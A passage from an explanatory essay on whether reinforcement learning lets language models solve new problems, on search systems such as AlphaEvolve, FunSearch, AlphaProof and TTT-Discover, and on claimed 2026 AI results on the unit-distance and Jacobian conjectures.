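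ProRL also started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, which had learned by RL. The starting model was therefore not a base model in the usual sense, and some of the solutions it could produce before ProRL's training may have come from R1's RL.

Small open models solve nearly all the problems on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 if they get 1,024 attempts, so these tests leave little room to show that reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a harder test. They started with 53,682 school-level competition problems and removed those with ambiguous or unsuitable answers, as well as those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. They kept a problem only if at least one of two stronger models arrived at the listed answer. They then gave a range of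 models with up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. Each model's test consists of the problems it never solved.

| Trained model | Further training | Problems the starting model never solved | Share solved after training, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | RL | 115 | 5.2% |
| ProRL, first version, 1.5 billion | RL | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version, 1.5 billion | RL | 115 | 9.6% |
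| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | RL | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation of a stronger model | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of a stronger model | 116 | 66.4% |

The lowest scores may not show any expansion. The researchers chose the problems because the starting model had failed on them, and some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average. It has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding within another 1,024 attempts without any training. A handful of such problems could produce a score of 5%, but they could hardly produce 21%.

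Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in the bottom two rows, learned long chains of reasoning by next-token prediction on a stronger model's writing. This expanded the range of problems they could solve far more than RL did for the other models, which complicates the idea that reward takes a model beyond prediction. The comparison isn't fair, because the models and the scale of training differ. But it does show that small networks could learn to solve most of these problems, so the RL models probably failed because they didn't find the right solutions to learn from. The stronger model could supply those solutions to the Qwen3 models, but how it became able to do so still needs to be explained.

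Mayilvahanan and colleagues also warn that automatic graders make mistakes. Some check only the first answer, so they mark a model wrong when it corrects itself. Others reject "5, 3, 4" when the listed answer is "3, 4, 5". These errors can make a problem look unsolvable when it isn't.

### Watching a new strategy form

When a method appears in an ordinary language model after RL, nobody can be sure whether it was in the pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a model only on a small world of symbols they had invented.

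The world has 20 letters and a list of rules that replace a letter with a string. If a rule turns b into dff, the model may expand b to dff or contract dff back to b. The pretraining text consists of long chains of these steps, in no particular direction. After pretraining, the model gets a long string and has to contract it to a single letter. It earns a reward of 1 if it ends with the right letter in the right format, whether or not the steps in between were valid.

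The researchers set the difficulty by limiting each solution to 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution written in single steps fits within the limit. At level 2, the shortest such solution is one step too long, at level 3 it is two steps too long, and so on up to level 5. To solve problems above level 1, a model has to take several steps at once. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can go straight from bae to a.

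| Attempts by the pretrained model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After RL, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. Each level had only 16 test problems, but the pretrained model solved none of the hardest 32 in more than 32,000 total attempts.

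RL on level 4 or 5 alone would probably have taught the model nothing, because every attempt would have failed. But 60% of the training problems were at level 1, and the rest were at levels 2 and 3. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts, and the pretrained model takes each one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It will take all three only once in a billion attempts. Easier problems may need just one of them. If the model attempts these in groups of eight, a particular shortcut will turn up in about 80 of every 10,000 groups, and each success will reinforce it. If training raises the chance of each shortcut to 90%, the model will take all three 73% of the time. It can therefore learn to solve the hard problem without ever sampling a solution to it.

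The training record is consistent with this. Because the rules are known, the researchers could classify every step the model wrote. At first it got better at single steps. Valid shortcuts began to spread around iteration 5,000 and overtook single steps around iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts in its solutions had also appeared at earlier checkpoints.

Training on filtered successes did worse. It improved faster at the beginning and then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest that this method copies every step of a successful attempt, including wrong steps that happened to do no harm. RL also uses the failures. If $n$ of the $G$ attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, RL makes it more likely only when

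$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}>0.$$

With unlimited attempts, the two methods would push the weights in the same direction, as described earlier. The researchers used four attempts per problem and attribute the difference to repeated training on such small samples. The formula gives a possible explanation of how this could happen, but it leaves out much of what happens in training.

Pretraining still mattered a great deal. RL produced few shortcuts when the pretraining text rarely showed several contractions in a row. It also did poorly in a check using another text with about as many contractions overall but fewer unbroken runs of them. The predictor had to learn to contract repeatedly before RL could compress that habit.

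A model might memorise each shortcut separately when working with a string of letters, so the researchers ran a similar test in which Qwen3-4B had to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They hid the usual names of the operations and taught the model single steps by ordinary next-token training. At four levels, solutions written in single steps did not fit within the limit. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at these levels, with 16 attempts at each circuit. Before RL, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. A program checked every step of the solutions, so lucky final answers can't explain the result.

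The model also used one kind of shortcut that it had never needed in training, on 7 of the 9 circuits where that shortcut applied. This shortcut closely resembled two that the model had practised. The model did not use a different kind, which turns "(X and Y) or X" into X, on any of 11 circuits.

This is the clearest evidence that RL can expand what a model can solve, though the tasks were difficult in an unusual way. The pretrained model had already learned every rule it needed, and RL added no new ones. The model lacked only a way to apply the rules within the token limit. RL combined known steps into procedures that the model then reused, much as a mathematician turns a familiar chain of steps into a lemma.

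### An agent that can look things up

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and read the results before it continues. Giving an agent more attempts can't always make up for allowing it too few steps in each one. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, it will fail however many attempts it gets, unless it already knows one of the facts.

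In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measured success for a given number of attempts and searches per attempt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on 200 questions and trained another copy to imitate expert answers to the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt. The training did not include the mathematics problems, for which the agent had no search tool.

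| Task | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the gap between the RL agent and the original widened with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on such tasks.

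The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. On the dependent searches, RL gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The gain was also the same for independent searches, so these totals don't show that expansion depends on linking one search to the next. And with only 64 attempts per question, a model that solves a question 1% of the time will more often than not fail all 64.

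The comparison with imitation is more convincing. On the dependent searches, the RL agent solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and missed one that the imitator solved. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. Here trial and error taught the agent something that copying experts did not. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL changed how the agent used the information it retrieved more than what it searched for. They describe this as a shift towards strategies the original model already had, which sounds much more like sharpening than their headline does.

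### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how often the starting model solved the test problems. In Du and colleagues' test, it solved them 23.5% of the time, so RL had no new solutions to find. At the hardest levels of the symbol world, it never solved the problems, so any success after RL counted as expansion. Researchers who use familiar mathematics tests tend to find sharpening, because the starting models can already solve nearly every problem on them given enough attempts.

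Longer training can narrow a model's range of solutions or add new ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the range shrank over 300 steps. In the symbol world, useful shortcuts took thousands of iterations to appear. The two counts aren't comparable because the models and tasks were so different, but a short experiment could easily record the narrowing and miss a later gain. But longer training alone is not enough. The second version of ProRL solved only two more of the 115 MATH-Beyond problems than the first.

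Whether parts of a problem earn separate rewards also matters. The symbol world included easier problems that needed some of the same shortcuts. A competition problem with a single final answer may have no such stepping stones, if it depends on an idea that no easier training problem requires. This difference probably explains more than the distinction between mathematics and agents does, because Zhai and colleagues' agent never trained on mathematics and so could not have shown what RL does there.

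The effect of model size is harder to isolate because nobody has varied size alone across these tests. Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer questions than their 1.5-billion-parameter ones, and on MATH-Beyond the best result for RL came from the only 7-billion-parameter model. But that model's developers also encouraged more varied attempts during training, with a higher temperature and a control that kept its choices from becoming too uniform. Mayilvahanan and colleagues think this may have helped it explore.

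### From small open models to the largest systems

Researchers run these tests on small models partly because making thousands of attempts per problem takes a lot of computing. MATH-Beyond used more than 20,000 hours of graphics processor time, with no model larger than 8 billion parameters. The tests also require both the trained model and the base model it started from, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models behind their leading systems.

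Experiments on small models show that RL can greatly improve a model's success rate on a single attempt without enabling it to solve any new problems, so a high score on a mathematics test doesn't show that RL discovered anything. RL can also enable a model to solve problems that its starting model failed more than a thousand times, so it isn't always limited to sharpening what the base model could already do. These results don't establish how much each effect contributes in a system with a much larger base model and far more RL.

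A larger base model could raise or lower that proportion. It has been trained on more text and retained more of it, so it can find more solutions without RL, and RL may have less to add on any fixed test. But it also succeeds more often at the parts of a hard problem, which gives RL more to reinforce and combine. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect larger open models to fail on some of their problems too, but they did not have the resources to check.

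## When a model works inside a search, which part makes the discovery?

In the experiment with invented symbols, reinforcement learning (RL) led a model to hard solutions by reinforcing one shortcut at a time. Small steps can also accumulate without any change to the model. An ordinary program can save the model's best output and put it back in the prompt with a request for an improvement. Several systems that have found new mathematics work like this, so a model might contribute to a discovery while only predicting plausible edits.

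### The arithmetic of keeping each improvement

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop, built at Google DeepMind. A person supplies a crude working program and a verifier that scores programs. In each round, a controlling program picks an earlier program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with its score and a few other programs for inspiration. The language model writes a change to the chosen program. The controlling program applies it, runs the verifier on the result and adds the new program to the database.

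Suppose that a result needs ten improvements, each building on the last, and that the model proposes the right one once in 100 tries. To write the finished result in a single pass, it has to get all ten right in a row, which happens once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. If the loop keeps each improvement as soon as it appears, each takes 100 proposals on average, so all ten take about 1,000. For $m$ improvements that each have probability $p$, the average numbers of attempts are

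$$\text{single pass: }\frac{1}{p^{m}}\qquad\text{keeping each improvement: }\frac{m}{p}.$$

The model's probabilities for each edit are the same in both cases. The loop changes the text the model is given to continue, so it reaches an output that the model would almost never write directly.

A better model still helps. If it is ten times as likely to find each improvement, the search needs a tenth as many proposals. But if the model finds each improvement only once in a billion tries, a search that needs ten improvements will take about ten billion proposals, which is too many for most purposes.

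The calculation also assumes that every improvement raises the score. For the 600-digit product, a verifier that only tests division gives every wrong factor the same score, so the loop has no partial progress to keep. In other problems, a program's score may have to drop before it can rise further. A loop that keeps only the best program would then get stuck, so these systems also keep a variety of lower-scoring programs.

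### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023, FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used such a loop to produce new mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that, for each feature, are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such triple. With four features, the largest has 20 cards. With eight, there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

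The language model wrote a short function that gave every card a priority, and a fixed program used the priorities to pick those 512 cards. The model therefore had to improve only 10 or 20 lines of code. Even so, just 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of code and uses much stronger models, from Google's Gemini 2.0 family. It needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions. Novikov and colleagues used it to search for a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they either worked only in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1, or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

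The language model did not write the 48 multiplications either. The search started from a standard program that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. Over 15 successive changes, the model rewrote much of that program, for example by adding random noise and a penalty for numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers. The improved program then found the multiplications by numerical search. At the illustrative rate of one success in 100 tries for each change, getting all 15 in a single pass would take 10<sup>30</sup> attempts on average, while a loop that kept each successful change would need about 1,500 proposals.

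Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 67 problems. One is to find a function that makes a certain ratio as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had earlier reached 0.8962, and in the new study it reached 0.9610 with a function made of 50,000 flat pieces.

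Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians in that study, describes AlphaEvolve in his blog post *math discovery at scale* as a variant of traditional optimisation tools, which search for the input with the best score. This description emphasises the search, but AlphaEvolve, unlike traditional tools, starts with a model trained on a great deal of code and mathematics.

### AlphaProof's learned search

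A system improving a bound gets a score at every step, but an unfinished proof has no score to show how close it is to completion. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, therefore uses a network that learns to estimate how many steps remain. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which has 3 billion parameters and works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Given the current state of a proof, the network also suggests several next steps, called tactics. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and spends more time on branches where the network estimates that fewer steps remain.

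AlphaProof's training began with next-token prediction on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The network then learned to imitate steps from human proofs in Lean, and finally was trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts to prove or disprove millions of statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored at silver-medal level, though this took days of computing.

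RL made the search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulated continuations per problem, while earlier versions could not reach that rate even with vastly more search. In this case, the search found successful attempts, and training on them improved the network's proposals in later searches.

When search alone can't solve a problem, AlphaProof can keep training. Another model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler versions, and the network learns from trying to solve them. The table shows the share of past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved, according to Hubert and colleagues. Computing time is for a single TPU, Google's chip for AI.

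| Method and computing time per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Using 360 times as much search added almost 23 percentage points in number theory but just over two in combinatorics. More search helps only if the network sometimes generates the steps a proof needs, and it apparently did not do so on most of the combinatorics problems.

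### Training the model on the problem it is trying to solve

In AlphaEvolve, the model's weights stay the same during the search, so it can learn from earlier attempts only through its prompt. TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), also updates the weights. It makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem in 50 rounds of 512, scoring the attempts and training the model on the results after each round. It also saves good solutions as starting points for later attempts. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

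Ordinary RL tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. Suppose that the best known program takes 2,000 microseconds and a new one takes 1,900. If the reward is proportional to speed, the new program earns only about 5% more, even though it sets a record. TTT-Discover instead weights an attempt with reward $R$ in proportion to

$$e^{\gamma R}.$$

If the slower program's reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 50, the faster one counts about 14 times as much. The system adjusts $\gamma$ during training because too high a value early on makes training unstable.

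One of TTT-Discover's results concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The numbers from 1 to $2n$ are split into two equal groups, and for each possible difference, we count the pairs, one number from each group, that differ by that amount. The problem is to find how small the largest count can be, as a share of $n$, when $n$ is very large. People had shown that 0.380927 was possible, and AlphaEvolve lowered this to 0.380924. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. It used an asymmetric function of 600 pieces, while AlphaEvolve's function was symmetric.

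Researchers disagree about where a system should store what it learns during a search. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a method that trains only a small model, which selects what to try next, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the solution. *HarnessTTT* (2026) compares training the model that writes solutions with training the one that proposes ways of searching. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) proposes a growing external memory instead, on the grounds that updating weights is slow and expensive and that current models already have the knowledge they need to use such a memory.

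Training a model during a search can also narrow the search too soon. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes how a model that learns from scores can come to favour whatever worked early. RL can cause the same narrowing in ordinary training, but here it could end the search before a slower but better approach has time to develop.

### What happens when researchers remove a part

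In an ablation, researchers remove or weaken one part of a system and run it again. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did this with FunSearch, running each version five times on a task related to cap sets in which a complete solution contains 3,003 elements.

| Version of FunSearch | Runs that found a complete solution |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| Shows the model one earlier program at a time instead of two | 1 of 5 |
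| Keeps a single population of programs | 0 of 5 |
| Never shows the model its earlier programs | 0 of 5 |
| Makes the model write the whole ordering, without the fixed program | 0 of 5 |
| Uses StarCoder, a weaker language model | 0 of 5 |
| Uses random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to settle much. If two versions were equally good and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22% of the time. The sizes of the partial solutions are more informative. The best partial solution from random edits was still 240 elements short of a complete one, even after more than 50 million programs, while the full system found a complete solution after about two million.

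StarCoder fell short too, but it did well enough to improve the best known lower bound on how fast cap sets grow as the number of features increases. Its developers had trained it to predict code, without RL to make it good at reasoning. That makes it one of the clearest cases of a next-token predictor helping to set a mathematical record inside a search.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran ablations on a different kind of task, writing a fast program for one of the calculations in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. Each version had 25,600 attempts, and the table shows the running time of its best program in microseconds. The best human-written program took 1,371 microseconds.

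| | Each attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from saved solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights change during the search | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Saving solutions made the biggest difference, as one would expect when each improvement builds on the last. But only the version that also updated the model's weights beat the best human. How it updated them also mattered, since a version that saved solutions but used ordinary average-reward RL reached only 1,986. These are single runs on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

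On the Erdős problem, repeated sampling with no training and no saved solutions beat AlphaEvolve. The best of 25,600 attempts reached 0.380906, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 (lower is better). The two results came from different models, but they show that an elaborate search is not always necessary.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this more widely. They took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. One method was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve. Another repeatedly sampled programs from the model and kept the best at the end. A third gave the model some of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score.

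Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Showing the model random earlier programs matched or beat it on six, so selecting the best-scoring programs was not essential. The comparison slightly favours the simple methods, which used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models from the same family. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem.

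These findings are compatible with the ablations of FunSearch because the models were far stronger by then. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will write the complete result about once in 1,000 attempts, so there is much less need to save its progress. For many of these problems, the model can also write a numerical optimiser in one attempt, and the optimiser then makes thousands of small improvements. But when the task is to write a very fast program, the language model has to propose the improvements itself.

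The simple methods and ShinkaEvolve fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. With a $20 budget, the simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports an advantage for a full search system. A simple baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the system's result at packing 26 circles into a square.

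These systems usually do worse with a weaker model, but how much worse varies widely. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse at matrix multiplication with only a small model. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced gpt-oss-120b with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the result on the Erdős problem was 0.380932, slightly worse than the best human result. In *CodeEvolve*, an open model with 30 billion parameters slightly outperformed a pair of Gemini models at packing circles into a square, but did clearly worse at packing hexagons.

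### The person who sets the problem

Ablations usually leave the problem and its verifier unchanged, so they can't show how much the people who designed them contributed. Gideoni and colleagues also changed the problem itself. One of their nine problems asks for a function that gives the lowest possible bound in an inequality. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method in their test also found 0.3521. They then rewrote the problem so that the programs searched a larger class of functions in a form that was easier to optimise. Every method then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

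Advice in the prompt also matters. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre, but in only one of three without them. Georgiev and colleagues note that formulating the problem well, or telling the system about a theorem, can make the difference between improving a bound and getting stuck.

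Part of the discovery can lie in working out exactly what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. They often realized that a requirement was missing only when they saw an early result.

### Can the credit be divided?

One view is that the loop makes the discovery and the model only supplies guesses. The table for the fast program supports this, since the model did badly without saved solutions, whether or not its weights changed. The matrix result also supports it, because a numerical search found the final answer. Someone who holds this view can accept that every guess was a prediction of what a programmer might write next and still say the whole system discovered something.

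A defender of the model can reply that some guesses are better than others. The random edits in FunSearch used the same verifier and loop, but their results levelled off. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had tuned them so that the edits could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding more operations they would have had to add by hand. On five tasks of increasing size, FunSearch solved four, while 1,024 copies of a conventional solver, running in parallel for at least 50 hours each, solved only the smallest.

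The model's tendency to write ordinary code may help the search. On one task, three of five FunSearch runs found a complete solution. All three solutions were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete solutions are. Short, conventional programs tend to produce regular objects, so this tendency probably led the search to these rare solutions, whereas a tendency toward likely text led models to wrong answers in the cipher tests. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the symmetry and restricted later searches to symmetric solutions, which allowed FunSearch to solve a larger task.

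Giving the model more knowledge to draw on also helps. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), the model consulted the scientific literature before proposing changes. On a task of predicting molecular properties, the search raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 without the literature and to 0.815 with it.

But we can't use either view to work out exactly how much credit each part deserves, because how much one part helps depends on the others. For the fast program, updating the weights cut the running time by only 78 microseconds when every attempt started from scratch, but by 858 when attempts started from saved solutions. The same four measurements therefore give saved solutions about 98% of the credit for the total improvement if we add the weight updates first, and about 79% if we add the saved solutions first.

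This is the best argument for a third view, that only the whole system can be credited with the discovery. That view is right about credit, but we can still ask what the model had to be able to do. In a loop with fixed weights, the model had to propose useful edits often enough for the search to finish. A new result from such a loop is therefore weak evidence that the model does anything beyond predicting plausible code, but strong evidence that a predictor of existing text can contribute to results it could not have written in one go.

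TTT-Discover differs because it changes the model's weights during the search, using scores on a single problem to shape what the model proposes. By the end of a run, the model's probabilities reflect part of what the search found as well as what the model learned in earlier training.

### When the model is also the judge

A reasoning model can carry out a similar search within a single text. It proposes a step, checks it, and goes back if it finds a mistake. Here, though, the same network both proposes the step and checks it.

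This matters most when good proposals are rare. Suppose again that a result needs ten steps, and that the judge always accepts a correct step but sometimes accepts a wrong one. If a proposal is correct with probability $p$ and the judge accepts a wrong one with probability $f$, the chance that an accepted step is correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The table shows the chance that all ten accepted steps are correct.

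| Chance that a proposal is correct | Judge accepts 1% of wrong steps | Judge accepts 0.01% of wrong steps | Judge accepts no wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |

If only one proposed step in 100 is correct, and a judge wrongly accepts one bad step in 100, about half the steps it accepts are wrong. A program that runs the code or checks the proof doesn't have this problem, provided that the check is sound. The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's. If the same network does both jobs, the share of wrong steps may be higher, because a network that treats a false theorem as true may use it in a proof and then approve the step for the same reason.

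Checking an answer can still be much easier than proposing one, as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,051. RL with a verifier can also reward a habit of checking, since attempts that catch their own mistakes succeed more often. The verifier then influences the model's judgement during training, even if no verifier is available when the model answers a new question.

A model that can judge its own work can also search where no program can supply a useful score. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic way to evaluate solutions, and TTT-Discover needs scores that rise gradually, not just a pass or fail. A reasoning model can instead judge whether an unfinished argument looks promising. AlphaProof combines the two kinds of judgement. Its network estimates which unfinished proofs are worth pursuing, and Lean checks whether a proof is correct, so a bad estimate wastes time but doesn't let a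 false proof through.

The amount of text a model can handle at once limits how far it can search on its own. Attempts in TTT-Discover average about 16,000 tokens, so 1,000 of them would total 16 million, almost 500 times what the model could hold in the researchers' setup. The outer loop avoids this limit by discarding most attempts and carrying forward only a few good solutions. Each attempt also includes a long stretch of reasoning in which the model evaluates its own ideas, and the verifier then scores the resulting program, so the system uses both kinds of search.

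## Do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show more than prediction?

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover set their records using programs that scored thousands of attempts. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a reasoning model had settled a famous open problem without such a program. By October, the company had published claimed results on 372 problems. If these proofs are correct and new, the models did more than repeat text they had seen. The proofs may still have come from a long search through combinations of known techniques rather than from new ideas.

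### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points placed one unit apart in a row give $n-1$ such pairs, and a unit square grid gives about $2n$.

Rescaling the grid does better. In a grid of whole-number points, each point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If the grid shrinks until that distance is 1, it has about $6n$ pairs. The distance √325 works in the same way and gives about $12n$, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways. By choosing distances with more and more such sums, Erdős reached

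$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the exponent could never stay above 1 by a fixed amount. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is on the order of $n^{4/3}$.

OpenAI's model proved the conjecture false. For some fixed $\delta>0$, there are arrangements of unlimited size with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

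The construction treats each point as a complex number $a+bi$, so moving one unit means adding a number of absolute value 1, such as $(3+4i)/5$. Such numbers come from factoring primes. For example, 5 splits into $(2+i)(2-i)$, and dividing the first factor by the second gives $(3+4i)/5$. In Erdős's grid, a prime splits into at most two factors, so getting more unit steps takes more primes, which require a larger grid. The new construction can keep the same primes and change the number system. It uses a series of ever larger systems from algebraic number theory, called number fields, in which the same prime splits into more and more factors.

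Let $f$ measure the size of the number field. Suppose the number of points grows like $A^f$, and the number of unit steps from a typical point that stay inside the set grows like $B^f$. The number of pairs is then roughly

$$n^{1+\ln B/\ln A}.$$

If $A$ were a million and $B$ were 2, the exponent would be 1.05, no matter how large the field became. Keeping $B$ above 1 is difficult because other quantities that grow with the field reduce the number of steps. The proof uses results from the 1960s by Golod and Shafarevich to show that suitable fields exist.

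*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, then found a construction with an exponent of 1.014114, as Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Even with that exponent, $n^{0.014114}$ reaches 2 only at about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> points. A program that scored actual sets of points by counting their unit distances would therefore have had almost nothing to guide it towards this construction.

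### Who checked the proof and who rewrote it

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or placed inside a search program. Researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by computer scientists, Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Sellke and Sawhney also consulted Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the number theory involved, and he soon convinced himself that the proof was correct.

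According to a footnote in Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The nine mathematicians later wrote a shorter and more general proof. Sawin noticed, for example, that one splitting prime was enough, while the model had used several, which required a more delicate argument. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, calls the original proof "completely valid" but says people improved it significantly.

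The computer scientist Cal Newport gave a different account in an email that Marcus published in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. He wrote that professional mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a proof. If that were right, people would deserve some credit for recognising the good idea. The footnote is better evidence because its authors studied the proof and the model's reasoning closely, although they too rely on OpenAI's account of how it ran the model.

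A computer has since checked the argument, which took 18 pages in the original proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line proof in Lean that assumes two theorems from earlier work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions another that runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep earlier result from first principles.

### The Jacobian conjecture

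A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, credited to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, appeared in July 2026. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if a map made of polynomials has a Jacobian determinant equal to the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. The determinant measures how much a map stretches area near each point. For example, the map that sends $(x,y)$ to $(x,\,y+x^2)$ has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map $(x,\,y-x^2)$ undoes it.

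A counterexample of this kind is much easier to check than to find. A standard algebra program can calculate the determinant, and if the map sends two different points to the same place, it has no inverse. The check doesn't show how the people and the model divided the work, so it is little help in working out where the idea came from.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had posed to an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model as an internal frontier model and links to the company's earlier announcement on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the shares in the table, and the approximate numbers are calculated from them.

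| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with published results | 372 | 9% of those posed |
| Claimed as fully solved | about 234 | 63% of the 372 |
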